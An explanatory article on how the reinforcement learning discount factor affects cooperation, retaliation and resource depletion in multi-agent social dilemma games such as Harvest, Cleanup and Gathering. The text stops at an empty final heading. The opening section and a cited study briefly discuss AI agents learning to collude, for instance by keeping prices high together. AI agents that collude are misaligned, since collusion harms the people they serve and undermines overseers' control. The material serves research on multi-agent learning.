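# How the discount factor affects cooperation among reinforcement learning agents in social dilemmas

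## The discount factor and the games used to study it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by giving it a numerical reward after each action. The agent gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward, in which later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. An agent with a γ close to 1 is patient, and one with a low γ is myopic. At γ = 0 the agent is fully myopic, and only the reward for its present action counts.

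The discount factor γ also affects how agents that learn together treat one another. Cooperation often requires an agent to give something up now, either for a later benefit or to avoid a partner's retaliation, and a myopic agent gives little weight to either. Collusion works similarly. Sellers who keep their prices high together each pass up a quick profit from undercutting because a price war would follow. A developer who worries that AI agents will collude might therefore train them to care only about the near future. Whether those agents would also lose the ability to cooperate where people want them to depends a good deal on the game, because patience can also make aggression worthwhile, and γ changes what an agent learns as well as what it has reason to do.

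Much of the evidence comes from four simulated grid worlds (Gathering, Wolfpack, Harvest and Cleanup) in which agents collect apples or chase prey.

### The discounted return

An agent takes one action per step and receives a reward rₜ at step t, which may be zero. The discounted return is the weighted sum of all these rewards:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Training pushes the agent towards the behaviour with the highest expected V. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), the DeepMind paper that introduced Gathering and Wolfpack, defines each player's long-term payoff this way, and so does the later work on Harvest and Cleanup.

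A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1−γ). This quantity is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. At γ = 0.9, one apple per step forever is worth 10 apples, the same as counting ten steps in full and ignoring the rest. The weights actually shrink smoothly, and a little under two thirds of the total weight lies inside the horizon. Patience can also be measured by the half-life, the delay at which a reward has lost half its weight, which equals ln(½)/ln(γ).

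| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Apples 50 steps away that are worth one apple now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 7 | 0.00003 | 194 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 69 | 0.37 | 1.65 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 693 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the horizon tenfold, from 10 steps to 100, while an experiment that varies γ in even increments from 0 to 0.9 covers only horizons of 1 to 10 steps. The effect of γ also depends on what counts as a step. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one step is a whole round, with a choice and a payoff. In Gathering, it is a single move on the grid, and an agent may need dozens of moves to reach the next apple. The same γ can therefore make an agent very patient in one game and hardly patient at all in another.

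Episode length and the number of training steps are easy to confuse with γ. Episode length is the number of steps after which the game resets to its starting state, and the number of training steps is how much practice the agent gets in total. Leibo and colleagues used a default γ of 0.99, episodes of 1,000 steps and 40 million steps of training, which makes 40,000 episodes. At that γ, the agents looked ahead about 100 steps, and from the first step of an episode, the last one carried a weight of about 0.00004. Neither longer training nor longer episodes would make them look further ahead. At γ = 0.999, episode length does matter, because the horizon is as long as the episode and the reset cuts off more than a third of the weight that the agent would otherwise place on the future.

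The third number is the probability p that a repeated game continues for another round. If a player does not discount, their expected total is Σ pᵗrₜ, the same formula with p in place of γ. A player who also discounts weights round t by (γp)ᵗ. Economists can therefore treat patience and the chance of continuing as one quantity, which they usually write δ. For a learning agent, however, the chance of continuing is part of the game, so the agent experiences games that end at random, while the discount factor is part of the training rule. A developer can change the discount factor without changing the game, and two agents in the same game can have different ones.

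### Q-learning and independent learners

Q-learning is the method behind many of the experiments. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the discounted return it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it sees the reward r and the new state s′, and it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction, and the max selects the highest-valued action a′ available in the new state. Suppose the current estimate is 2, the action earns no reward, the best estimate in the next state is 5, and α is 0.1. With γ = 0.99 the estimate rises to 2.295. With γ = 0 it falls to 1.8, because the agent ignores the value of the next state. The discount factor appears only here, as a multiplier on that value. A reward that comes k steps after the action that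 caused it affects that action's estimate through k such corrections and is multiplied by γᵏ. Leibo and colleagues store the estimates in a neural network, called a deep Q-network. Their agents explore by acting at random, on every step at first and on one step in ten by the end. Other algorithms use γ in a similar way. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used an actor-critic method, which learns a policy and a value estimate together. In that method, γ discounts the rewards of the next few steps and the estimated value of what follows.

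Independent learners are agents that each run such an algorithm on their own reward and treat the others as part of the environment. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, trace the scheme to a 1993 paper by Tan. It is simple and it scales, but it loses Q-learning's single-agent guarantee that the estimates converge to the correct values, given suitable learning rates and a finite number of states and actions. The proof requires an environment with fixed rules, and here each agent's environment changes as the others learn. Independent learners also do not reason about each other's reasoning. An attacker can learn from its own falling rewards that a rival hits back a few steps after an attack, provided γ gives those steps some weight. But if the rival becomes more hostile over thousands of episodes, the update rule does not link the change to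 what provoked it.

### Social dilemmas, from actions to policies

In a social dilemma each individual is tempted, or frightened, into behaviour that leaves everyone worse off. The textbook version has two players who choose once, at the same time, between cooperating and defecting. There are four payoffs: R (reward) for each when both cooperate, P (punishment) for each when both defect, T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if

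1. R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
2. R > S, so that it beats being exploited;
3. 2R > T + S, so that it beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
4. T > R or P > S, or both.

The fourth condition supplies the motive to defect. Game theorists call T > R greed and P > S fear, and the three classic games differ in which of them holds. Leibo and colleagues illustrate them with these payoffs:

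| Game | R | S | T | P | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | greed and fear |

Such a matrix does not represent time. A fishing crew shows more or less restraint over a season, sees only part of what the other boats do, and must be able to fish. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to policies instead of single actions. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for whatever it observes. The agents play a Markov game, which has a changing state and in which the players' actions together determine both the rewards and the next state.

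Policies are classed as cooperative or defecting by a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent fires at its rival. Policies that score below a lower threshold are cooperative, those above an upper threshold are defecting, and those in between are neither. R is then the discounted return to each player when both follow cooperative policies from a given starting state, and T, P and S are the corresponding returns for the other pairings. If the four values satisfy the inequalities from some starting states, the Markov game together with its two sets of policies is a sequential social dilemma. These values can't be computed by hand for a grid world, so researchers estimate them. They train some agents under conditions that encourage cooperation and others under conditions that encourage defection, play them against each other in every combination, and average the rewards until the averages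 settle.

Because the payoffs in this definition are discounted, whether a game counts as a dilemma can depend on γ. Suppose that two restrained players each collect one apple per step indefinitely, while two greedy players each collect three per step for ten steps and then nothing. At γ = 0.99, R is 100 and P is about 29. At γ = 0.9, R is 10 and P is about 19.5, so the first inequality fails. In discounted terms, stripping the orchard is then better for both players, and their individual and joint interests no longer conflict. R and P are equal at a γ of about 0.96.

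Hughes and colleagues extended the definition to groups. R_c(ℓ) is the average payoff of cooperators when ℓ of the N players cooperate, and R_d(ℓ) is that of defectors. Full cooperation must give a higher payoff than full defection, R_c(N) > R_d(0), and than being exploited, R_c(N) > R_c(0). Defectors must also do better than cooperators when few players cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. A Schelling diagram, which plots the two payoffs against the number of other players who cooperate, shows which of these motives is present. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma *intertemporal* if, over a short enough horizon, the policy with the highest return is always a defecting one, whatever the others do. The definition does not include γ, but an agent with a short effective horizon is in nearly the same position.

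### The rules of the four games

All four games run on a two-dimensional grid, and each agent sees only a window around or ahead of itself. They differ in what an agent must do to cooperate and in who has to wait for what.

Gathering is a game in which two players collect apples. An apple gives a reward of 1 to the player who collects it, then disappears and grows back after a fixed number of steps. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a separate fixed number of steps. A hit earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while. The experimenters adjust the two delays to make apples scarcer or hits more damaging, and they measure aggression by how often players fire while both are in play. Cooperating means not firing. A cooperator loses no immediate reward, since it can keep picking apples instead of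 stopping to aim, but it gives up the chance to have the apples to itself some steps later. The rival benefits at once by staying in the game. A defector has to wait for its reward, which helps explain why patient agents turned out more aggressive in Gathering.

In Wolfpack, two players, the wolves, chase a third, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set capture radius receives a reward, and each receives more if both are there. The rationale is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while a pair can guard it. The wolves cooperate by hunting together. They can find each other first and then close in, or one can find the prey and wait beside it for the other. A wolf that waits passes up a smaller reward it could have had sooner, and both wolves receive the larger reward at the capture. The measure of cooperation is the average number of wolves present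 per capture.

Harvest is a game about a common-pool resource, a shared stock that regrows but that anyone can deplete. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced it as the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, and Du and colleagues note that later papers call it Harvest or Commons Harvest. Each apple is again worth 1, but how fast apples return depends on how many are left nearby. In the five-player version that Hughes and colleagues used, an empty spot regrows its apple with a probability per step of 0.005 if one apple remains within two squares, 0.02 if two remain, and 0.05 if three or more do. If none remains, the probability is zero until the episode ends. If the number of nearby apples stays constant, the average wait is 200, 50 or 20 steps, compared with effective horizons of 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.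 The original game used probabilities of 0.01 for one or two nearby apples, 0.05 for three or four, and 0.1 for more than four.

Agents cooperate in Harvest by leaving apples unpicked where few remain. An agent that does this gives up an apple within reach, which another agent may take a moment later. Apples then regrow faster over the next tens or hundreds of steps, which benefits whichever agents are nearby. Agents can also sanction one another. In the original game, they can fire a beam that removes its target for 25 steps. The beam carries no direct reward or penalty, though firing it takes some time. Hughes and colleagues replaced it with a fine that subtracts 1 from the reward of the agent that fires and 50 from the reward of the agent it hits.

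Cleanup poses the opposite problem, a public good, meaning a benefit shared by all that someone must give something up to provide. Apples grow in a field only while a distant river stays clean enough. Waste enters the river with probability 0.5 on each step until it covers 40 per cent of the water. The apples' growth rate falls linearly as waste builds up, reaching zero at 40 per cent. Every episode begins with waste just above that level, so no agent can eat until one has cleaned the river. Agents carry a cleaning beam that removes waste and the same fining beam as in Harvest.

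Agents cooperate in Cleanup by going to the river and removing waste, which they must do repeatedly because it keeps accumulating. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), a later study of learned cooperation that uses the game, stresses that cleaning brings no immediate reward and requires leaving the apple field. The cleaner therefore misses the apples it could have collected in the meantime. Apples grow only after enough waste is gone, and most go to the agents who stayed in the field. A cleaner gets a share only if some are left when it returns. Cooperating in Cleanup therefore takes a long sequence of unrewarded actions, whereas an agent in Harvest could cooperate by accident, by holding back.

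Cleanup and Harvest both remain in regular use. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rewrote them, along with other dilemmas, to run on graphics processors, and report training at least 50 times faster than with an earlier standard suite. This speed helps in studying γ, which may require many complete training runs. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) adapted the two games for language model agents and hid some of the rules, so that the agents have to discover them over five consecutive trials. The formal description of the game still contains a γ, but it has no influence on what the models do, because they play from prompts and notes and are not trained on the game's rewards.

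### Measuring how a group does

An agent's own reward is a poor measure of how the group is doing, since one agent may do well while the orchard dies. Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures, and most later work has kept at least some of them. In each, Rⁱ is the undiscounted sum of agent i's rewards over an episode of T steps with N agents.

Collective return, also known as efficiency, is the total reward of all agents divided by T. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

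E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rⁱ − Rʲ| / (2N Σᵢ Rⁱ)

Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same. It is 0.75 for two agents with 30 and 10 apples, and 0.2 for a group of five in which one agent takes everything. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. In a 1,000-step episode, it is about 500 for a steady harvest and about 100 for a group that strips the map at an even pace in the first 200 steps. Peace is the average number of agents not in time-out. With twelve agents, it is 12 if none are removed, and each 25-step removal in a 1,000-step episode lowers it by 0.025.

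Some games need more specific counts. In Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues count the waste cells that agents clean. In Harvest, they track apples eaten separately from collective return, because a fine of 50 can cancel out the reward from many apples. SocialJax measures restraint in Harvest by counting the apples left on the map.

All of these measures are undiscounted. An agent trained at γ = 0.9 learns to do well over about ten steps, but researchers evaluate its group over all 1,000 steps. A low collective return at a low γ may therefore come from agents that successfully optimized their training objective.

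## How discounting changes the incentive to cooperate

A higher discount factor γ gives a self-interested agent two reasons to cooperate, because its own restraint may bring it more reward later and a rival's retaliation becomes worth avoiding. If the agent already knows the rules and how the others will behave, simple arithmetic shows how high γ must be in each case. A higher γ can also make attacking a rival worthwhile, as in the game Gathering.

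### Restraint as an investment

Suppose that an apple, if left in place, adds g apples per step to what the agent collects from the next step on. Eating the apple now gives 1. Leaving it gives

gγ + gγ² + gγ³ + … = gγ/(1−γ)

If g = 0.01, or one extra apple per hundred steps, the discounted sum of the extra apples is 0.09 at γ = 0.9, 0.99 at γ = 0.99 and 9.99 at γ = 0.999. Eating the apple now is worth 1, so an agent should eat it at γ = 0.9, leave it at γ = 0.999, and be almost indifferent at γ = 0.99. The two choices are equal at γ = 1/(1+g), which is 0.9901 here. Being able to eat the apple later does not change this threshold, because waiting one step and then eating returns γ(1+g), which exceeds 1 exactly when γ is above the threshold. If the game resets after 1,000 steps, the sum at γ = 0.999 falls to about 6.3.

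In a shared orchard, an agent that leaves an apple gives up the whole apple but receives only part of the regrowth. If five agents collect equal shares of the regrowth, leaving the apple is worth 0.018, 0.198 and 2.0 to that agent at the same three values of γ. A γ of 0.99, almost enough for a sole owner, is far too low for a member of this group. With N agents, leaving the apple is worth as much to the agent as eating it when the effective horizon is 1 + N/g steps. That is 101 steps for one agent, 501 for five, and 1,201 for twelve, which is longer than an episode of Harvest.

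If a rival may also eat the apple first, with probability q on each step, waiting a step and then eating is worth γ(1−q)(1+g). With g = 0.01, this is less than the value of 1 from eating now for every γ once q exceeds about 0.01, even if the agent would keep all the regrowth for itself. An agent that expects a rival to take the apple within about a hundred steps should therefore eat it now, however patient it is.

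The value of 0.01 is an illustration, since g is not fixed for apples in Harvest. Under the original rules, an empty spot's regrowth probability is 0.01 with one or two apples nearby, and it rises at the third apple and again at the fifth. Eating one of two nearby apples therefore leaves the probability unchanged, while eating the last one stops regrowth at that spot. The illustrative g is the loss when a single empty spot depends on a last apple, which is the smallest nonzero loss under these rules. If ten empty spots depend on that apple, g is 0.1, or 0.05 with the slower regrowth that Hughes and colleagues used. The table gives the lowest γ at which leaving the last apple is worthwhile.

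| Empty spots that depend on the apple | g | One agent | Five agents | Twelve agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, original rules | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.9992 |
| Ten, slower regrowth | 0.05 | 0.952 | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| Ten, original rules | 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.980 | 0.992 |

These values are somewhat too high because regrown apples also speed up regrowth, but they are too low wherever another agent is likely to take the apple. In the last row, the usual γ of 0.99 is more than enough for one agent but slightly too low for twelve.

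Experimental results are consistent with the arithmetic on group size. Perolat and colleagues, whose default γ was 0.99, found that a lone agent on a small map came close to the best possible harvesting policy. Groups on a larger map learned to deplete it, and at the worst point of training they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. In another run, only one of twelve agents could fire the time-out beam. That agent drove the others out of a small territory and harvested sustainably there, much as a sole owner would, while the other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map.

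Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, added agents to a version of Harvest one at a time and continued training after each addition. In all five runs, the orchard stayed productive with two to four agents and collapsed with five to seven. They attribute the collapse to the same imbalance, in which the harvester keeps the whole apple but everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth. At a fixed γ, the formula implies such a tipping point at N = gγ/(1−γ). However, their experiment did not vary γ, so it supports only the part of the formula that concerns N.

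Willis and colleagues study a remedy in which each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Eating the apple is then worth only s to the eater, while its share of the evenly spread regrowth stays the same. Leaving the apple is at least as good as eating it if gγ/(N(1−γ)) ≥ s. With five agents, g = 0.05 and γ = 0.98, each agent must give away a little over half of its reward to meet this condition. At γ = 0.9, even an equal split fails, because a sole owner would eat the apple too.

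### The rule for harvesting a renewable stock

Economists who study fisheries express patience as a discount rate r, where γ = 1/(1+r). The condition γ ≥ 1/(1+g) then becomes g ≥ r, so an owner should leave the apple if its growth rate is at least the discount rate. The mathematician Colin Clark applied this comparison to fisheries and whaling in the early 1970s. He treated the animals in the sea as capital, to be kept only if they grow at least as fast as money invested elsewhere. If harvesting costs nothing, a sole owner reduces the stock until one more fish left in the sea would add r fish per period. If even a very small stock grows more slowly than r, harvesting it to extinction is most profitable. Clark argued that this could be true of blue whales, which breed slowly.

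The stock that a sole owner keeps depends strongly on γ. Suppose a stock of S apples grows by 0.02·S·(1 − S/100) per step, so that without harvesting it levels off at 100. An owner with γ = 0.999 keeps about 47 apples, close to the 50 that give the largest steady harvest. With γ = 0.99 the owner keeps about 25. With γ = 0.9 the discount rate is 11 per cent per step and the stock grows by at most 2 per cent, so the owner harvests every apple.

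The initial size of the stock also matters. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, let the benefit of a harvest vary non-linearly with its size. Extinction was then optimal when the interest rate exceeded the growth potential of the species, but only if the initial stock was small. Cropper, in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, added a minimum viable stock and found that a sole owner who starts with a small enough stock will drive it to extinction at any discount rate. Harvest is similar in that a patch can't recover once its last apple is gone, so an agent that arrives after that gains nothing there from being patient.

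Most of this theory concerns a single owner, but *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models fleets that share a stock. Each fleet's catch depends only on the current stock, not on what the others did before. Suppose there are two fleets, and each one's benefit is the logarithm of its catch. Measure the stock as a fraction of its maximum, and let the fish left uncaught, x, grow to x^α by the next season. A joint owner would leave a fraction αγ of the stock, where γ is the discount factor, while two separate fleets leave αγ/(2−αγ). With α = 0.5, that is 45 per cent against 29 per cent at γ = 0.9, and 49.5 per cent against 33 per cent at γ = 0.99. In this example, a higher discount factor makes the fleets leave more fish but does not bring them closer to what a joint owner would leave. To close the gap, they have to respond to each other's past behaviour, which *Long-Term Competition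 in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) allows in the same model.

### The threat of retaliation

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest setting for retaliation, since it has no stock to look after. Two players face the payoffs T, R, P and S in every round. Both play grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. A player who never defects earns R in every round, for a discounted total of R/(1−γ). A player who defects gets T once. The partner defects from then on, the best reply is to defect as well, and both earn P. Cooperation is the better choice if

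R/(1−γ) ≥ T + γP/(1−γ)

Multiplying by 1−γ gives R ≥ (1−γ)T + γP, and rearranging gives

γ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

The right-hand side, the reciprocity threshold, is the gain from a single defection divided by the drop from the temptation payoff to the punishment payoff. The threat is credible because once both players expect defection, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone. A player can always secure at least P by defecting, so no punishment is harsher than P in every round, and no strategy can sustain unbroken mutual cooperation below the threshold.

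In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through the case T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, where the threshold discount factor for cooperation is 0.5. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5.0 and defecting 5.67. At γ = 0.6, the values are 7.5 and 6.5. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) rescales the payoffs so that T = 1 and P = 0. With r for the rescaled R and δ for the discount factor, the condition for cooperation becomes r + δ − 1 ≥ 0. The left-hand side is δ minus its threshold, which is −0.1 at γ = 0.4 and 0.1 at γ = 0.6 in Garrido-Merchán's example.

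Cooperation requires more patience when the punishment for defecting is milder, so a pair of agents can be patient enough to cooperate under one retaliatory strategy but not another. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so it punishes one defection for only one round. Its opponent can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning T and S in alternate rounds. Garrido-Merchán shows that this beats steady cooperation when γ is below (T−R)/(R−S), which is 2/3 with the same payoffs. At γ = 0.6, alternating is worth 7.81 and steady cooperation 7.5.

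*Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010) starts from the result that when players have different discount factors, grim trigger is an equilibrium only if each player's factor is above the threshold. One myopic agent therefore rules out this equilibrium, however patient its partner, because it will defect to get T and ignore the punishment that follows.

### How late can retaliation come?

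Applying the threshold to a grid world requires the four payoffs. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, estimated them for Harvest with two agents. Their cooperators do not fire at each other and sometimes wait for apples to regrow. Their defectors stun the other agent and harvest everything. The average rewards per step were about 0.3 for mutual cooperation, 0.06 for mutual defection, 0.9 for a lone defector and −0.01 for its victim. The victim's payoff is negative because it is stunned most of the time and each agent loses 0.01 per step. They also calculated the payoffs for the Coin Game, in which each of two agents earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2.

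| Game | T | R | P | S | Lowest γ, grim trigger | Lowest γ, tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrido-Merchán's example | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Coin Game, two agents | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.667 | none |
| Harvest, two agents | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.714 | none |

The Harvest threshold of 0.714 looks easy to meet, as it corresponds to an effective horizon of 3.5 steps. But it assumes that the victim strikes back on the very next step, and in a grid world retaliation takes longer. Suppose it comes k steps after the defection begins. The defector earns T for k steps and P after that, so cooperation is the better choice if

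R ≥ (1−γᵏ)T + γᵏP, that is, if γᵏ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

The threshold now applies to γᵏ. With the Harvest payoffs, γᵏ must be at least 0.714.

| γ | Longest delay at which retaliation still deters |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 steps |
| 0.95 | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 33 steps |
| 0.999 | 336 steps |

In this version of Harvest, a hit stuns its target for 25 steps. If the victim retaliates as soon as it recovers, the delay k is 25 steps, so at γ = 0.99 the factor γᵏ is 0.78 and the threat of retaliation deters defection. If the defector hits the victim again before it can act, the delay is 50 steps, γᵏ falls to 0.61, and the threat no longer deters defection. Victims in these measurements were stunned most of the time, so a defector may well land that second hit.

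Altmann and colleagues trained their Harvest agents at γ = 0.99 and say that any value of at least 0.95 would work. This applies to their own training method, in which agents adjust one another's rewards so that, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector receives the sucker's payoff S and its victim receives the temptation payoff T. Cooperating then gives an agent more reward immediately, so the method does not rely on the threat of later retaliation. Agents that did rely on that threat would face a much stricter requirement on γ, since at γ = 0.95 a punishment 25 steps away keeps only 28 per cent of its weight.

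Agents in Harvest also see only part of the map, so a defection may go unnoticed for a while. If the partner notices it with probability d on each step and then defects for ever, the condition becomes

γ/(1−γ) ≥ (T−R)/(d(R−P))

With the Harvest payoffs, the right-hand side is 2.5/d. If a partner notices defection at once, cooperation requires a γ of at least 0.714, as before. The required γ rises to 0.962 if the partner notices with probability 0.1 per step, and to 0.992, above the usual setting, if that probability is 0.02. Punishment is still possible when harvesters cannot observe one another's actions. Tarui, Mason and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*, designed a harsh punishment for users of a shared resource in this situation. Whether it sustains cooperation depends on the discount rate, the growth rate of the resource, the price of the harvest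 and the number of users.

Under the Harvest payoffs, two restrained agents earn 0.6 per step between them, while a defector and its victim earn 0.89. So 2R is below T + S, and the game fails the third condition in Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, although it meets the ordering T > R > P > S that Altmann and colleagues use to classify it as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents that took turns exploiting each other would average about 0.445 each, compared with 0.3 for mutual restraint. Tit-for-tat therefore cannot sustain restraint at any discount factor, because an agent playing against it always earns more by alternating between defecting and cooperating than by cooperating every time.

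Taking turns also requires less patience than mutual restraint. Suppose each turn lasts m steps, and that if an agent refuses to sit out its turn, both defect from then on. Sitting out is worthwhile if γᵐ ≥ (P−S)/(T−P), which is 0.083. At γ = 0.9, turns can last up to 23 steps, whereas mutual restraint requires retaliation within 3. This assumes that the orchard yields as much to each exploiter, but one that harvests everything may leave little for the next. Even so, counting how often agents hold back could miss the kind of cooperation that earns them the most reward.

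### Possible is not the same as likely

When γ is above the threshold, cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium at every γ, because a player whose opponent always defects earns S by cooperating and the larger payoff P by defecting.

Patience does reduce how much trust a player needs. Suppose a player thinks that its partner plays grim trigger with probability μ and otherwise always defects. Opening with cooperation is the better choice if

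μ [ (R−γP)/(1−γ) − T ] ≥ (1−μ)(P−S)

With Garrido-Merchán's payoffs, a player whose discount factor is exactly at the threshold of 0.5 must be certain that its partner will reciprocate to justify cooperating. The required probability falls to one half at γ = 0.6 and about 6 per cent at γ = 0.9. The payoff S does not affect the threshold, but it matters here because it helps determine how much a player loses by trusting the wrong partner.

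Garrido-Merchán argues from the threshold that the discount factor in an experiment's configuration file decides whether cooperation is an equilibrium of a sequential social dilemma. On this view, an experiment that finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 has measured the threshold of 0.5, not a property of the learning algorithm. He adds that researchers routinely overlook this.

The claim is sound for the lower setting. At γ = 0.4 the payoffs alone rule out stable mutual cooperation, so a researcher would be wrong to blame the algorithm for the defection. The claim explains less at γ = 0.6. Garrido-Merchán himself makes this point using the folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin proved for discounted games in 1986. If the players are patient enough, almost any pair of average payoffs that both prefer to mutual defection can arise in some equilibrium. In his example, the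 players could average 3 each, or one could average 4.3 and the other 1.01. Cooperation at γ = 0.6 is therefore evidence about the algorithm, which settled on one of many equilibria.

The agents' memory also matters. A policy that ignores past rounds can't retaliate, and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it can sustain only mutual defection, whatever γ is. One bit of memory is enough for grim trigger. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a reported cooperation rate reflects the memory and the discount factor at least as much as the algorithm, and that comparisons of algorithms should hold both fixed.

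*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) shows that whether agents learn to cooperate can depend on their initial value estimates. Q-learning agents that remember past play can settle on any of several policies. The paper proves that they learn to cooperate if their initial estimates are well above the true values and they learn in small steps. These agents start out always defecting, pass through an intermediate policy, and end at a cooperative one called Pavlov, which cooperates after any round in which both players made the same choice. The proof relies on the high initial estimates, which are separate from the discount factor.

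The threshold is also harder to locate in a grid world than in a matrix game. The value of 0.5 holds when each round is one step and each player sees every move. In Harvest, the required γ also depends on how soon a victim can retaliate, how often it notices a defection, how fast apples regrow, and how many agents share them. Researchers can still find the threshold experimentally by varying γ and holding the rest fixed, as they have done in small resource games and repeated matrix games.

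## Gathering and Wolfpack: patient agents defected more

When Leibo and colleagues varied γ in Gathering and Wolfpack, the more patient agents defected more readily in both games. The reasoning about restraint and retaliation suggests the opposite, that patience should favour cooperation.

The result comes from Leibo and colleagues' third experiment, in which they changed the agents as well as the games. They took the idea from social psychologists, who have proposed that how much people consider future consequences affects how cooperative they are. In a simple learning agent, the discount factor stands in for this trait. Leibo and colleagues regard their agents as a model of cooperation that arises by habit rather than deliberation.

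### The experiment

Each of the two agents has a deep Q-network with two hidden layers of 32 units, which is small by modern standards. The network takes an image of the squares in the agent's view and estimates the value of each of eight actions: stepping in one of four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam and standing still.

In Gathering, the measure of defection is the firing rate, which includes missed shots. Trained agents still make some random moves, so if the count includes these, even an agent that never chose to fire would be recorded as firing on about 1.25 per cent of steps. In Wolfpack, the measure is two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, which equals the share of captures made by one wolf alone.

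Leibo and colleagues plotted these measures for agents with different discount factors, against the scarcity of apples in Gathering and the size of the group bonus in Wolfpack. Agents with a higher γ fired more in Gathering and hunted alone more in Wolfpack. When apples in Gathering were very abundant, though, even the patient agents did not learn to attack. The paper's text reports only the direction of the effect, not its size, and the only value of γ it states is the default of 0.99.

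### Aggression as an investment

Leibo and colleagues suggest that patient agents probably defected more in Gathering because an attack brings a reward only after a delay. An agent that gives little weight to later rewards has little reason to attack.

Suppose that an agent gives up one apple while it turns, aims and hits its rival twice. Five steps after it begins, the rival leaves the game for 25 steps, and during that time the agent collects 0.1 more apples per step than it otherwise would. The time-out of 25 steps matches a recent version of Gathering in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), in which language models write the players' policies. The other numbers are illustrative. In general, if the attack costs c apples, the delay is d steps, the time-out is n steps and the gain is g apples per step, attacking pays when

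gγᵈ(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ) > c

With these numbers, the left-hand side is about 2.1 at γ = 0.99 and 0.55 at γ = 0.9. In discounted terms, the patient agent therefore gets back more than twice the apple it gives up, while the myopic agent gets back just over half. An agent breaks even at γ ≈ 0.94. The table shows the left-hand side for other time-out lengths, to compare with the one apple given up.

| Length of time-out | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
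|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 25 steps | 0.55 | 2.11 | 2.46 |
| 100 steps | 0.59 | 6.03 | 9.47 |

For a 25-step time-out, most of the effect of patience comes between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, because the 100-step horizon at γ = 0.99 covers nearly all of the benefit. Lengthening the time-out from 25 to 100 steps adds almost four apples at γ = 0.99 but only 0.04 at γ = 0.9.

The formula also fits what Leibo and colleagues found when they varied the game. Agents became more aggressive when apples were scarce (higher g) and when time-outs were long (higher n). When apples regrow faster than one agent can pick them, removing the rival adds nothing, so g is zero and no discount factor makes an attack worthwhile. Leibo and colleagues explain the peaceful patient agents the same way.

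The timing of payoffs matters more here than any general link between patience and cooperation. In a donation game, where an agent can give up some reward to help another, refusing benefits the agent immediately and any loss of goodwill comes later. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested language model agents in such a game at discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, and most models cooperated more at higher values.

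### Why retaliation did not keep the peace

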